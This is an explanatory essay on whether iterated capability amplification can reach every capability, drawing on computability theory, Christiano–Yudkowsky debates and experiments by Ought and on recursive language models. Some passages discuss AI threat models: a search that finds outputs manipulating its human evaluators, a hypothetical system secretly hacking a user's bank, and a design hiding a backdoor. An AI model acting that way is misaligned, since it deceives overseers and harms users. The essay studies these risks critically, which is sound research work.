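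Christiano doesn't mention Post, and the mathematicians who study closed classes don't discuss amplification. The comparison is an inference from the definitions, and the resemblance is close but incomplete. In both cases, applying an operation to members of a set can't produce anything outside it. But gates combine only with one another, while amplification also uses a person and their tools. A property that the policy has and the person lacks therefore doesn't prove that amplification is limited, because the person could supply what is missing, just as adding the constant 1 to AND and XOR makes them universal.

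### A function that only one brain contains

Christiano gives one example with a proof. Suppose a person's brain encodes a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. The only way to find the value of f on a string is to read the string to the person, at one bit per second, and hear their answer. Let the amplification procedure last N seconds, and let 𝓛 contain every policy that someone could implement with access to f on inputs at most N bits long.

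Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 involves running copies of it and consulting the person. By definition, the copies use f only on inputs of up to N bits. The person can't receive more than N bits during the procedure, so their contribution also uses f only on those inputs. The amplified policy is therefore in 𝓛 as well. Each later round starts from a policy in 𝓛 and has the same time limit, so it also produces a policy in 𝓛.

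If the procedure lasts a day, N is 86,400, and f still can't be computed on strings of 86,401 bits. Knowing f on shorter strings doesn't help, because a random function's values are independent of one another. For example, someone who knows f on all 14 strings of one, two or three bits still knows nothing about its value on 1010.

Long inputs are a problem only when the answer for a long string doesn't depend in a known way on the answers for its parts, as with f. Suppose the person instead reports whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Under the same time limit, an amplified system could handle a longer string by cutting it into pieces, asking about each piece and counting the "odd" answers.

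The proof shows that 𝓛 is closed, but unlike with Post's classes, closure is not enough. An obstruction also requires that no policy in 𝓛 can become as good as any policy outside it. A policy that gave the correct value of f on one long string and got everything else wrong would be outside 𝓛, and an amplified policy would easily beat it. The example therefore meets Christiano's definition only if policies are ranked by how much of f they get right.

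The other, more important qualification is that a circuit for f on four-bit strings does exist, since NAND gates can produce any table with 16 rows. But there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, such tables, and the system has no information about which is right. A procedure could output the correct value of f(1010) by luck, so "cannot evaluate f" must mean "cannot do better than chance". AND and OR gates fail to make NOT because no suitable circuit exists, whereas in Christiano's example the circuit exists but nobody can identify it. The argument's last premise, that the composite can find the procedure or get it from someone, is therefore the one that fails.

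How much this matters depends on what f contains. Christiano points out that if f is just random bits, nobody needs it, because any other random bits would do as well. If it encodes information about the person's values, he thinks the loss is tolerable. The worst case is that f encodes something useful for acting effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions, because a system without f might then lose out to a competitor that has it.

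### Facts about the world

A system can't learn the boiling point of a substance nobody has studied, or what someone ate for breakfast, by reflection alone. Reflection can draw out the consequences of the information the component already has, but the rest has to come from observation. Nobody disputes this limit, and it applies to any reasoner.

Christiano singles out facts about what people value. However intelligent a system is, it may not be able to learn these from a day with one person, because that might require long reflection by the person or research in neuroscience. This could be a real obstruction, but he doesn't consider it an important one. Even with a minimal understanding of human values, a system could grasp that people want to avoid terrible outcomes, stay in control of it, and keep it from falling behind its competitors. It could follow those aims until it learned more.

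In the meantime, he concedes, the system would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things. A commenter replied that a poor understanding of "terrible" could by itself be catastrophic, since computers think fast enough that formal human control might not matter. This objection is about safety while the system is learning, and doesn't show that the system would never learn the missing facts.

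### Skills that don't come apart

Some human abilities work only when the person sees the whole task. Translation, which Zhu calls hard to break into parts, may be one of them. Wei Dai (2018) explains in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* that a translator's knowledge may be stored in the connections of their brain so that only a whole sentence, with its context, can bring it out. If an amplified system gives one person the verb and another the object, neither can use everything they know, and combining their answers doesn't recover the unused knowledge.

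Christiano has credited Dai with this argument and said that his random-function example partly covers it. In both cases, some knowledge is accessible only through a large input. But translation has plenty of structure, since a sentence's translation is usually related to the meanings of its words. Dividing a sentence is therefore likely to lose only part of the skill, whereas dividing an input to f loses everything. Finding out how much of the translator's skill would be lost requires experiments, because a proof about random functions can't settle it.

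Dai applies the same reasoning to dividing tasks. To divide a request well, a person has to understand what the user means, know how to carry it out, and stay corrigible, meaning helpful while keeping the user in control. Each of these may rely on knowledge that the person can't put into words and can't fully use without seeing the whole request. If the system also splits up the task of dividing tasks, it could lose the skill that amplification depends on.

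Christiano had proposed to go on dividing tasks anyway and accept an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the billion most common queries. Dai expected such an overseer to take requests too literally. An ambiguous sentence often doesn't look ambiguous to someone with a shallow grasp of the language, so the overseer wouldn't know to ask for clarification. His example was a system that is told to make money for its user and secretly hacks into the user's bank, unaware that the user would object. Christiano answered that this would be a failure of competence and that designers could probably avoid it.

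The forum essay *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* considers a more extreme skill, the intuition of the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. He compiled nearly 3,900 results, often without being able to explain where they came from. The essay finds no reason to think that explicit, verbal steps could reproduce this intuition, but accepts that such steps are enough to check the results.

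An anecdote in the essay shows why this distinction matters. Houses on a street are numbered from 1 to n, with n between 50 and 500, and the puzzle is to find n and a house x such that the numbers to the left of x have the same total as those to its right. This reduces to x² = n(n+1)/2. A group of clerks could test all 451 values of n separately and find that n is 288 and x is 204. Ramanujan immediately gave a continued fraction, a kind of nested fraction, that solved the whole class of such problems. The clerks would answer the original question correctly, but their search would produce nothing like his general solution.

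If the skill belongs to a computer program instead of a brain, a team may be able to recover it by figuring out how the program works. A commenter on the Ramanujan essay found this plausible but doubted it would be quick. The team might first have to decipher an obscure algorithm and develop new theory to explain it, and the effort could grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the original computation. Composition could then reproduce the skill in principle, but might take too much work to be useful in practice.

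### Concepts too large for one consultation

Some concepts may be slightly too complicated for any single copy of the component to understand, which Christiano calls the most interesting obstruction. The general-relativity textbook is an example. He thought that ordinary ways of collaborating mostly do not address this problem. A closely related problem, how to judge experts' arguments quickly, seemed to him easier to study and nearly as difficult.

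A function of many arguments can always be built from functions of two arguments. Goldstern and Pinsker note in *A Survey of Clones on Infinite Sets* that this holds even when the arguments come from an infinite set. Someone who can combine only two messages at a time is therefore not limited by that alone, provided that every way of combining two messages is available, but nobody expects a person to meet that condition.

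Christiano has argued in forum discussions that anything people can formalise can be spread over many short-lived workers. One worker might hold one condition a theory must satisfy, a second might hold another, and a third might reason about "whatever satisfies both". In his view, intuition mainly helps people reach conclusions faster than they would by formal steps. The cell-by-cell construction supports him to some extent, since its consultants jointly run a computation whose tape none of them could read. But the consultants have a complete set of rules, which a physicist trying to understand a new theory lacks.

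There is a proof that amplification falls short for the random function, but none for large concepts, because nobody has identified a property of short consultations that composition preserves and that understanding general relativity lacks. Christiano has asked critics for specific kinds of knowledge that can't be distributed, and plausible examples are easier to find than proofs. Without a proof, the obstruction is a conjecture supported by people's difficulty imagining how the work would be done.

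### Whether an untrained person would still be universal

Christiano's general reply to the loss of knowledge is that amplification doesn't have to preserve what the person knew. A translator learned the language from texts and conversations, and a system can be given those as data. Amplification has to produce a good way of learning from data as it arrives. For any skill that is lost when work is divided, he therefore asks whether a person who had never learned it would still be universal. If so, the system can learn the skill again, though this takes extra time.

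This makes the threshold depend on how well the component can learn rather than on what it already knows. The random function is such an unfavourable case because nothing outside the person's brain contains f, so there is no data from which to relearn it. Translation has plenty of outside evidence, and some human abilities may lie in between, because people partly inherit them through evolution and the experience that shaped them is no longer available. It is unclear how much of ordinary judgement is like that.

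Dai raised two objections to relearning. First, if the system has to learn language and judgement from outside sources, the weak components do little beyond carrying out literal instructions, and designers might as well apply machine learning to those sources directly. Second, if the sources include people, the original difficulty returns. Showing someone large amounts of material at once risks manipulating or corrupting them, which is a reason for using small consultations, but showing them only small pieces fails to draw on some of what they know.

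The second objection is more serious. Christiano's reply assumes that the system can learn a skill without already having it. That is probably true of translation, but it is less clear for the ability to understand requests and divide them sensibly, because the system needs some of that ability to organise its own learning. A component that lacks it entirely might never begin to learn it, so an untrained person could fall below the threshold even if one exists.

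### Why reasoning has no checklist like Post's

A set of gates can be tested for universality by checking it against five classes. Similar checklists exist for parts that handle more than two values. Szendrei (2024), in *Ivo G. Rosenberg's Work on Maximal Clones and Minimal Clones*, explains that any finite set of values has finitely many maximal closed classes, and that every set of functions that is not universal lies inside at least one of them. For three values there are 18 such classes. In 1965 Ivo Rosenberg announced a description of the classes for every finite number of values, with a 90-page proof.

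A bounded consultation has finitely many possible messages, so Rosenberg's list would apply to a component that always gave the same answer to the same messages. But the list would be far too long to use. One family alone has a class for every set of messages except the empty set and the full set, and each class consists of the functions whose output stays in the set whenever all their inputs are in it. For single-byte messages, which have 256 possible values, that makes 2²⁵⁶ − 2 classes, or more than 10⁷⁷. The list is also a test for the wrong property, since an ordinary computer attached to the system can already produce every function on a finite set of messages.

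If messages can be of any length, the guarantee may fail, because a set of functions could lie inside no maximal class and still not be universal. In *Clones from Creatures*, Goldstern and Shelah constructed a closed class that omits some functions but lies inside no maximal class. Their result applies to sets as large as the whole numbers and assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute. Goldstern and Pinsker write that describing all the maximal classes on an infinite set "seems rather hopeless".

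Human and model reasoning is much less well defined than any of these cases. The same person may answer the same question differently on different days, and Christiano's notion of a better policy is informal. Someone who finds an invariant can still use it to prove a ceiling, as in the random function example. But nobody has proved that oversized concepts are an obstruction, or that they, missing facts and indivisible skills are the only possible ones, so a method that overcame all three could still be blocked by something no one has thought of. Christiano recommended working from both sides, looking for harder obstructions and for amplification methods that overcome them.

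## Where the program comes from

Anyone who can follow written rules without mistakes can serve as a universal machine. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, Turing wrote that a man with paper, pencil and rubber who is "subject to strict discipline" is "in effect a universal machine". He called a person working from written instructions a paper machine, and he thought one could play "a not very bad game of chess". The person would only follow the rules, which somebody who understood chess would have had to write.

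A careful clerk is enough to meet the computational threshold. But a universal machine with an empty tape does nothing useful, and neither does an office of clerks without instructions. An outsider can write the program, a mechanical search can find it, or the clerks can work it out together. If an outsider writes it, the office's abilities come from the outsider, and amplification contributes only the patient work of following the program.

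### The Hessian-free challenge

Much of Yudkowsky's objection concerns this gap. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018), he imagines copies of an agent that each run for at most one day. The agent starts with only concrete arithmetic but is bright enough to understand algebra by the end of the day. He asks how a system of such agents could invent Hessian-free optimization, a technique for training neural networks, "without just operating a Turing machine that operates an AGI". An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability.

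Training a network means adjusting its weights to reduce its error. The gradient gives the slope of the error for each weight. The Hessian is a table of second derivatives, which record how each slope changes as each weight changes. A network with a million weights has a Hessian with a trillion entries, which is usually too many to work with. But the training method only needs the product of the table H and some direction v, and it can get that by comparing two gradients:

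Hv ≈ (∇E(w + εv) − ∇E(w)) / ε

Here E is the error, w the weights and ε a small number. Suppose the error is x² + 3xy, and x and y both equal 1. The gradient is (5, 3). Raising x to 1.1 changes it to (5.2, 3.3), and dividing the difference by 0.1 gives (2, 3), which is the first column of the Hessian. A worker who knew algebra could check this arithmetic in a few minutes, but to invent the method, the worker would have to know what second derivatives are for and notice that the full Hessian is unnecessary.

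Yudkowsky conceded that hardly anyone still used Hessian-free optimization. He chose it because people can picture a second derivative as acceleration, but he knew of no everyday metaphor for Hessian-free optimization that would be good enough for engineering design. Even if there were one, someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

The one-day limit comes from distillation, which needs many recorded examples of people at work. As Yudkowsky understood the proposal, designers couldn't collect enough examples if each person had to work for a month. He thought a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things. But he also understood that the first components would be less intelligent than an average person. He wasn't sure that one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent fire or the wheel.

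Without the condition about Turing machines, the challenge would be easy to meet in principle. The workers could execute an AGI program one step at a time, just as the clerks added one to a binary number, and the AGI would invent the method. Yudkowsky compares these workers to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine. He grants that the dog is computationally universal, but someone must already have the AGI program, and the dog doesn't decide what the program does.

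### Why good intentions may not reach the whole

The philosopher John Searle imagined a person who speaks only English sitting in a room and following written rules for handling Chinese symbols. To people outside, the replies seem to come from a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that following such rules can't amount to understanding Chinese, since the person inside understands none of it. Yudkowsky reverses the argument, arguing that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the person inside still can't order the food they like in a Chinese restaurant.

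Christiano had described to Yudkowsky a system of people who each live for a single day and pass around the phone numbers of other people, with nobody understanding the whole system. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". If the bureaucracy understands Hessian-free optimization and its members don't, their decency can't guide how the method is used. Letting them break the rules when they think it right wouldn't help, because they couldn't tell whether the method was serving good ends or evil ones.

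Any arrangement that produces the right output is enough to support a claim about computability. Alignment also requires the components to understand enough of what the system is doing to influence it. The easiest way to build a universal computer out of people is to have them execute code blindly, but this gives up the safety that amplification was supposed to provide.

One commenter on the challenge argued that if the members of a large system faithfully carry out a tree search, examining possible actions and what each would lead to, their own values hardly matter. The result depends instead on whether tree search was the right approach and whether the system judges the final outcomes well. The alignment problem then moves from the members to the plan for combining them, where the commenter thought it might be just as hard.

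Ordinary companies offer some reassurance. Another commenter observed that they achieve things no employee could achieve alone, yet usually behave in ways only moderately out of line with what people want. The commenter attributed this to executives having a good idea of the whole plan, even though they depend on managers for the details. An amplified system could have a similar hierarchy if the people at the top can follow the plan in outline. But it is unclear whether someone who has known algebra for a few hours could follow even the outline of a plan that relies on calculus.

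### Christiano's replies

Christiano agrees that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned. In his replies to Yudkowsky, he argues that misalignment results from particular optimization pressures, where some process selects strongly for a result and produces a system with unintended aims. He wants to start with weak agents that contain no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that increase capability without adding harmful optimization, and then repeat.

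A commenter objected that such pressure is everywhere, since even ordinary people who act on someone else's behalf have their own interests. Christiano answered that removing it was his goal and that he had never claimed to have done so. He listed several ways it might enter the system. People in the system might optimize deliberately to keep up with competitors. Patterns of thought might spread through the system because they are good at spreading. A person might also start to pursue harmful ends in some situations.

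The two also disagreed about what to learn from AlphaGo, the Go program that Christiano offered as a model of amplification. AlphaGo's neural network suggests moves, and a tree search explores where they lead. The network then learns to predict the search's results, which gives the next search better suggestions. Yudkowsky pointed out that the designers already understood the search algorithm and that a formal measure of success kept the system aimed at winning. He contrasted it with a network that plays somewhat better the longer it runs, up to a limit. Training a second network to start from the state the first reaches after 100 steps wouldn't lead to unlimited progress, he argued, because the setup has no measure of whether the moves are improving.

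Christiano conceded that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like. He didn't see this as a strong objection, because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually, even when each has only a short time. But this amounts to saying that people are above the universality threshold, which is what Yudkowsky doubts.

Christiano says of new ideas, as he does of large concepts, that workers can divide up anything they can state formally. A commenter thought that this would depend on how long each worker has. The commenter found it plausible that 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could match one scientist working for a year, because a newcomer might need a day or two to absorb what the others had found and would then have several days to add to it. But the commenter doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes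 each could match one scientist with a week, even though their combined time is about 190 years. They would have too little time to understand the project and could contribute only as "human transistors", carrying out steps of a program they don't understand.

If workers have T hours and need R hours to catch up, they have T − R hours left for new work. R grows with the project unless someone keeps condensing the results. Another commenter could imagine research in which catching up takes the entire week, so each scientist disappears just before they can contribute. Yudkowsky's workers, who have only one day, are worse off unless they can do useful work on one part of a theory without learning the rest. Christiano believes they can, and the disagreement is largely about how often that is true.

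Christiano suggested an experiment. Inventing new optimization methods was far beyond the machine learning of the time, but he thought researchers could try tasks that looked even harder to him, if he first knew which ones Yudkowsky would consider hard. In the comments, a defender of the approach predicted good demonstrations, within one or two years, of people breaking such problems into tiny pieces without acting as transistors. When someone asked about this two years later, the demonstrations hadn't appeared. The defender reported reasonable progress on easier physics problems but admitted it was much slower than hoped.

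Christiano himself doubted that anyone would solve the problem soon. The conclusion of *Capability amplification* describes amplification as apparently less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined. The general-relativity textbook, which he raised as a difficulty for his own proposal, is very close to Yudkowsky's challenge. An important difference is that anyone can test a new optimization method by training networks with it, whereas there is no mechanical test for a very good textbook.

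### A search that needs no supplied program

When a mechanical test does exist, a general procedure can find the program by itself. The mathematician Leonid Levin described it in 1973. It works for any problem whose solutions a machine can check, such as finding a proof or a route through a maze. It tries every program and gives short programs more time than long ones. In round k, it takes each program with a length l of at most k bits, runs it for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps and checks the output. If nothing passes, it starts the next round, in which each of these programs gets twice as many steps.

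Suppose that some program of length l solves the problem in t steps. The search will find it once 2ᵏ⁻ˡ is at least t, which happens when k is about l + log₂ t. In a suitable code, where no program is the beginning of another, round k takes at most 2ᵏ steps. The total cost is therefore roughly

2ˡ × t,

apart from a small constant factor and the time spent on checking. A 10-bit program that needs 1,000 steps would cost about a million. The searcher doesn't have to know the program or how long it takes. The factor 2ˡ also stays the same as the problems get larger, so Levin's search eventually keeps pace with the best program for the task, apart from a constant factor.

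A clerk could carry out this search by following rules. The premise that the composite can find the right procedure is therefore true for problems with a mechanical check, and Turing's threshold still applies. But the constant factor is enormous. A 100-bit program is about as long as 12 characters of text, and there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, bit strings of that length. A computer that performs a billion billion steps per second would need some 40,000 years to find such a program, even if it finished in a single step. A programming language designed for the task makes the right program shorter, but designing it takes some of the knowledge that the search was supposed to make unnecessary.

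This gives a rough measure of what a better component contributes. If a person's guesses include the right idea once in a thousand attempts, the search needs about a thousand attempts on average instead of 10³⁰. Christiano has similarly described creative insight as something a system can simulate by brute-force search, perhaps with a human proposing the candidates. In principle, a clerk with unlimited time could find anything a better component finds, but the reduction in attempts can be so large that it determines whether the system finds anything at all in practice.

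Levin's search also accepts the first output that passes the check, whatever else that output does. In Yudkowsky's example, running a program for solving Rubik's cubes shows whether it solves them and how many moves it takes, but not whether it also switches the computer's memory in a pattern that sends out mobile phone signals. It is much easier to verify that a program does X than that it does nothing else, which he calls the "X-and-only-X" problem. The risk is greater if the check is a person's approval. He expects that a powerful search for whatever gets approval from one-day workers would find ways of manipulating them.

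This is the blind optimization that Christiano wants to keep out. He accepts that a brute-force search might find an attack on the process that evaluates solutions, but he hopes that this process can be much larger than the search and that its work can be divided. If a candidate contains reasoning about how to subvert the system, the evaluators have to understand that reasoning. To do so, they need only the kinds of search that the candidate itself uses, which are easier than the search that produced it. The searches therefore get easier at each stage, which avoids an endless regress. This argument assumes that the evaluators can follow the candidate's reasoning.

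In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano considers attacks on the evaluators. An attack is a series of messages that makes someone stop behaving cooperatively. He assumes that some measure of a query's complexity exists, and that a group can break a large query into simpler ones until it reaches "foundational" queries too simple to divide. If these are all simpler than the simplest attack on an individual, the group can answer the large query without showing anyone a message complex enough to be an attack. Yudkowsky doubts that people can divide large queries in this way.

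### Understanding what a search has found

Ascription universality requires a question-answering system to be better informed than any computation C, which rules out running a program and trusting it because it works. Christiano's main examples in *Towards formalizing universality* are computations that resemble Levin's search. In these examples, C tries programs until it finds one, f, that correctly predicts the answers to old questions, and then applies f to new ones. To satisfy the standard, a team that runs C would also have to learn whatever can be inferred about the world from f's success.

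How difficult this is depends on how f works. Suppose f reasons from explicit axioms, such as that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. A consultation tree with access to the old questions can follow the deductions and see that the axioms make the known answers probable. By Bayes' rule, the axioms are then likely to be true. If f is a physical simulation instead, the tree also has to search for "bridging" hypotheses that connect the simulated quantities to things people can describe.

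One of Christiano's examples is a program that fills in a table of numbers by maximising a mathematical quantity under constraints, then reads its forecast from one corner of the table. Each row corresponds to a fact about the world, but the rows are unlabelled. A clean argument for why the method works might not exist, or might be much harder to find than the method itself. Christiano hopes that a careful reasoner could still work out what the rows mean. The correct interpretation would explain both the constraints and the accurate forecasts, so it might be simpler than two separate explanations.

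Christiano calls this discussion speculative. He is more worried about opaque programs that "just work" than about AI systems that design other systems for reasons someone could follow. A system that met the standard would help with the Rubik's cube problem. In an example from the comments, C proposes a computer with a hidden backdoor that an attacker could use. If the backdoor would work, a universal system knows about it. But nobody has proved that a team of people could meet the standard, and Christiano thinks none of the practical systems he suggests would meet it without additional mechanisms.

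### An encoding that may hide the work

Even in pure mathematics, it can be hard to say whether a machine or its input is doing the computing. In 2007 the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram offered $25,000 for a proof of whether a certain Turing machine with two states and three symbols was universal. Alex Smith, a student at the University of Birmingham, won the prize by proving that it was. But his construction starts with an infinite, non-repeating pattern already on the tape, whereas the usual definition allows only a finite input on an otherwise blank tape.

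The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt disputed the proof on a public mailing list. He argued that similar reasoning would make linear bounded automata universal, even though their memory is too limited for that. Smith answered that someone would have to keep restarting such an automaton by hand, whereas his machine restarts itself. He could also point out that the process that prepares his tape is too simple to be universal on its own.

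The simplicity of the preparation doesn't prove that Smith's machine is universal by itself, because two systems that aren't universal separately can be universal together. For example, a machine whose only memory is a stack, from which it can remove only the top item, isn't universal, but adding a second stack makes it universal. Whether Smith's machine counts as universal therefore depends largely on which starting tapes the definition allows.

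The same question arises when a researcher divides a problem into clever sub-questions for the components to answer, because the dividing may be the real research. A fair test would use one fixed set of instructions for a wide range of tasks and leave the dividing to the components. Christiano's example of salt and sugar would fail this test because the person chose all the questions.

### Letting the components divide the problem

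Ought, a research organisation that set out to test whether people can divide up difficult thinking, defined this kind of system formally. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* includes a version of the consultation tree in which a person, H, who receives a question x can draw on at most n calls in total:

f(x, n) = H(x, H_limit n)

Ought would like a guarantee that, for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of computation is enough. One of Ought's examples is "What is 351 * 5019?" H could ask one copy for 351 × 5,000 and another for 351 × 19, receive 1,755,000 and 6,669, and add them to get 1,761,669. This rule for splitting a multiplication works for any two numbers, and most people learn it at school. Most questions have no such rule, so H would have to work out how to split the question each time.

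Ought tested a more limited ability in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The researchers prepared short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether one step of an argument was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. Together, the participants could identify some of the bad arguments by finding implausible steps. But they often disagreed about individual steps, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

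This result is modest evidence that people can check divided work with very little context. It is weaker evidence about where the program comes from, because the participants received arguments that someone else had already divided. The disagreements are still a problem for more ambitious schemes, because a system that divides its own problems has to judge whether a proposed division makes sense, and a person who sees only one piece may find that hard.

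The alignment researcher John Wentworth thought that experience with real organisations was strong evidence against the approach. In *Rant on Problem Factorization for Alignment* (2022), he called the consultation tree "The Infinite Bureaucracy". Its supporters sometimes argue that it would avoid the failures of real bureaucracies because everyone in it would be trying to help. Wentworth replied that many of those failures happen without bad motives, because coordination is difficult even when people want the same thing. He said the essay stated his underlying intuitions, which were harsher than his considered view.

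The comparison with bureaucracies has limits, because copies of one person share a vocabulary and habits of thought, and an amplified system can use far more consultations than any company has employees. But more workers don't help if nobody knows how to divide the problem, which is often the case with difficult problems. People trying to understand a new phenomenon may not discover which parts can be studied separately until they have largely understood it.

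Researchers can now run such tests with language models instead of hiring people. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab store a long input in a Python programming session instead of giving it to the model directly. The model writes code to look at parts of the input and calls a language model on the pieces. It decides how to split the input, because the researchers don't specify a division for each task. It can also store the results and combine them with more code.

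One of their tests, OOLONG-Pairs, asks for every pair of entries in a long list that meets some condition, so the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the list's length. The F1 score combines the share of correct pairs that the system found with the share of its reported pairs that were correct. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored below 0.1% when it read the list directly, while the recursive system built on it scored 58%. Alibaba's open model Qwen3-Coder also scored below 0.1% by itself and reached 23% in the recursive system.

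Both recursive systems had a Python session, so both could in principle run any program. The gap between 58% and 23% therefore can't come from a difference in computational universality. It probably comes from how well each model chose what to do with the session and how accurately it handled the pieces, although the experiment doesn't separate these two factors.

The results also suggest a source for the program that Yudkowsky and Christiano largely left out of their exchange. Unlike a worker who knows only arithmetic, a language model has been trained on many descriptions of how people divide problems, and it can adapt one of them to a new task. But Yudkowsky's original example, Hessian-free optimization, is useless as a test for such a model, because published explanations of it are likely to be in the training data. The tasks in *Recursive Language Models* mostly involve finding and combining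 information in long texts, which have fairly obvious places to divide, and the calls in the main experiments went only one level deep. To test Yudkowsky's claim, researchers would need a method or concept that is absent from the training data and too difficult for any single consultation to invent.

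## Costs in time, memory and communication

Computability theory counts a problem as solved if a machine eventually halts with the right answer, however much time and memory it uses. A capability also has to work within limited resources. A system that takes a year to compute tomorrow's weather can't forecast it, even if its program is correct. Composition might therefore reach every capability in the computability sense and still miss most of the ones people want. How much it misses depends on the overhead, meaning the extra steps, memory or messages a task needs when it goes through a general procedure.

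### The overhead of a universal machine

A universal machine has to look up every step of the machine it imitates, and if it has only one tape, its head spends most of its time moving along the tape. *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms* (Hartmanis and Stearns, 1965) analyzed this slowdown for imitating machines with several tapes, which resemble real computers more closely. A one-tape machine can imitate them by interleaving the contents of all their tapes on its own, but it has to sweep across everything written so far for each step it imitates. T steps can therefore become about T², so a million steps can become roughly a trillion. For some tasks, no one-tape method avoids this quadratic slowdown.

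*Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines* (Hennie and Stearns, 1966) showed that a second tape removes most of the slowdown, reducing the time to simulate T steps to about T log T. The simulating machine keeps the symbols it will use next in a home column, with storage areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on to either side. The areas start half full, so most steps move only a few symbols near home. When the nearby areas run out, the machine uses its second tape to reshuffle a longer stretch. A reshuffle that reaches the i-th area takes about 2ⁱ steps, but it leaves all the nearer areas half full again, so at least 2ⁱ⁻¹ simulated steps pass before the next one that large. Each size of reshuffle therefore adds a constant number of steps per simulated step on average, and there are about log T sizes, or about 20 when T is a million.

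The same method gives a universal machine with the same kind of overhead, although the constant depends on the machine it simulates. In the office of clerks, this would mean that a bookkeeper with a good filing system adds little to the work of following a general procedure.

### Small machines that seemed exponentially slow

For about forty years, the simplest universal machines seemed to need much more time and memory. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) trace the problem to the early 1960s, when Marvin Minsky found a universal machine with seven states and four symbols. It works by simulating a 2-tag system, which reads the first symbol of a string, appends the symbols given by the rule for that symbol, and deletes the first two symbols of the string. John Cocke and Minsky had proved that 2-tag systems can simulate any Turing machine, but their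 method wrote the contents of the tape in unary, where the number n takes up n symbols. A tape with 40 binary digits could need about a trillion symbols. To read one digit, the system went through the whole string to test whether its length was odd or even.

Woods and Neary (2006), in *On the time complexity of 2-tag systems and small universal Turing machines*, found an encoding that keeps the digits separate. The rules read only one symbol at a time, so to locate the next digit, the system repeatedly crosses out every second remaining digit until only the one it needs is left. This takes about log n passes for n digits. Simulating t steps of a Turing machine then takes at most about t⁴(log t)² steps, and a later improvement gives Minsky's machine the same bound. Neary, Woods and colleagues (2013), in *Wang's B machines are efficiently universal*, made a similar improvement for an electromechanical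 machine by the logician Gisbert Hasenjaeger, which has four states, two symbols and three tapes.

The exponential slowdown came from an inefficient way of encoding the data, and simple components can avoid it. But a polynomial slowdown can still make a computation impractical. The smallest standard machines, including the 15-state machine that Schuurmans had a language model run, have a bound of about t⁶ steps to simulate t steps. Leaving constants aside, a thousand steps could become 10¹⁸. Slightly larger machines need only about t², or a million steps, and their memory grows only in proportion to that of the machine they simulate. According to the argument from universality, a better component saves time and adds no new capabilities. Here it could reduce the number of steps by a factor of a trillion, which would amount to a new capability when time is limited.

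### No fixed budget is enough

Hartmanis and Stearns also proved that some solvable problems lie outside any given time limit. They considered machines that print an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, with a limit of T(n) on the time taken to print the first n digits. One can list every sequence that a machine can print within the limit by going through all machines and altering each one to print only 0s after it first exceeds the limit. A new machine can then compute the i-th digit of the i-th sequence on the list, for each i, and print the opposite as its own i-th digit. Its output is computable but differs from every listed sequence in at least one digit, so no machine can print it within T(n). A larger limit would allow this sequence, but the same argument produces another sequence outside the larger limit.

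The faster simulation by Hennie and Stearns shows how much larger the budget has to be. If T log T becomes negligible compared with U as the inputs grow, some function is computable within U but not within T. For example, some tasks are possible in about n³ steps but not in n². Computer scientists call such results time hierarchy theorems.

A composite with fixed limits on time, memory and communication cannot solve every solvable problem, however good its component is. Composition can reach every capability only if these resources can grow without limit. Even a brilliant reasoner working alone faces the same restriction when given a deadline, so the restriction is not specific to amplification.

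Constant factors don't matter in this theory. Hartmanis and Stearns proved that for any machine, another can print the same output in half the time, or a tenth. But the faster machine works by packing neighbouring squares into one. Doing this four times makes a machine 16 times faster, and if the original squares held a 0 or a 1, each new square can hold any of 65,536 symbols. In the office, each clerk would have to read a much longer slip and use an enormous rule table. The speed comes from a more capable component, which designers of an amplified system are trying to do without.

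### A slow tree and a fast imitation

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky asks that any slowdown be closer to 20 to 1 than 1,000,000 to 1. The larger figure came from a scheme in which designers train a million separate predictors, in the hope that at least one is faithful, and then discard the rest. Christiano had mentioned this scheme as one possibility but had since become pessimistic about it. He agreed that a millionfold slowdown was unacceptable and was stricter than Yudkowsky about smaller ones, writing that "even a 10x slowdown is almost totally doomed". If a safe system runs ten times slower than an unsafe one with the same abilities, competing projects are likely to overtake it.

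A tree of people answering one another's questions is far more than ten times too slow, but Christiano doesn't intend anyone to use the tree. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* writes the cycle as

A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])),

where H is the person and A[n] is the assistant after n rounds. Users only ever deal with the assistant. When a commenter complained that amplification gave up on speed, Christiano replied that the amplified process was never meant to be competitive. Its inefficiency affects how many rounds of training are necessary, but he expected the model's own rate of learning to be the main limit. Only a few people in the tree are ever at work at once, because the trained model stands in for the rest.

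In the earlier example, five nested rounds of 100 consultations each required ten billion consultations for a single answer. With distillation, each training example takes 100 calls to the latest model. If each round needs a million examples, five rounds take 500 million calls, and each answer after that takes one call.

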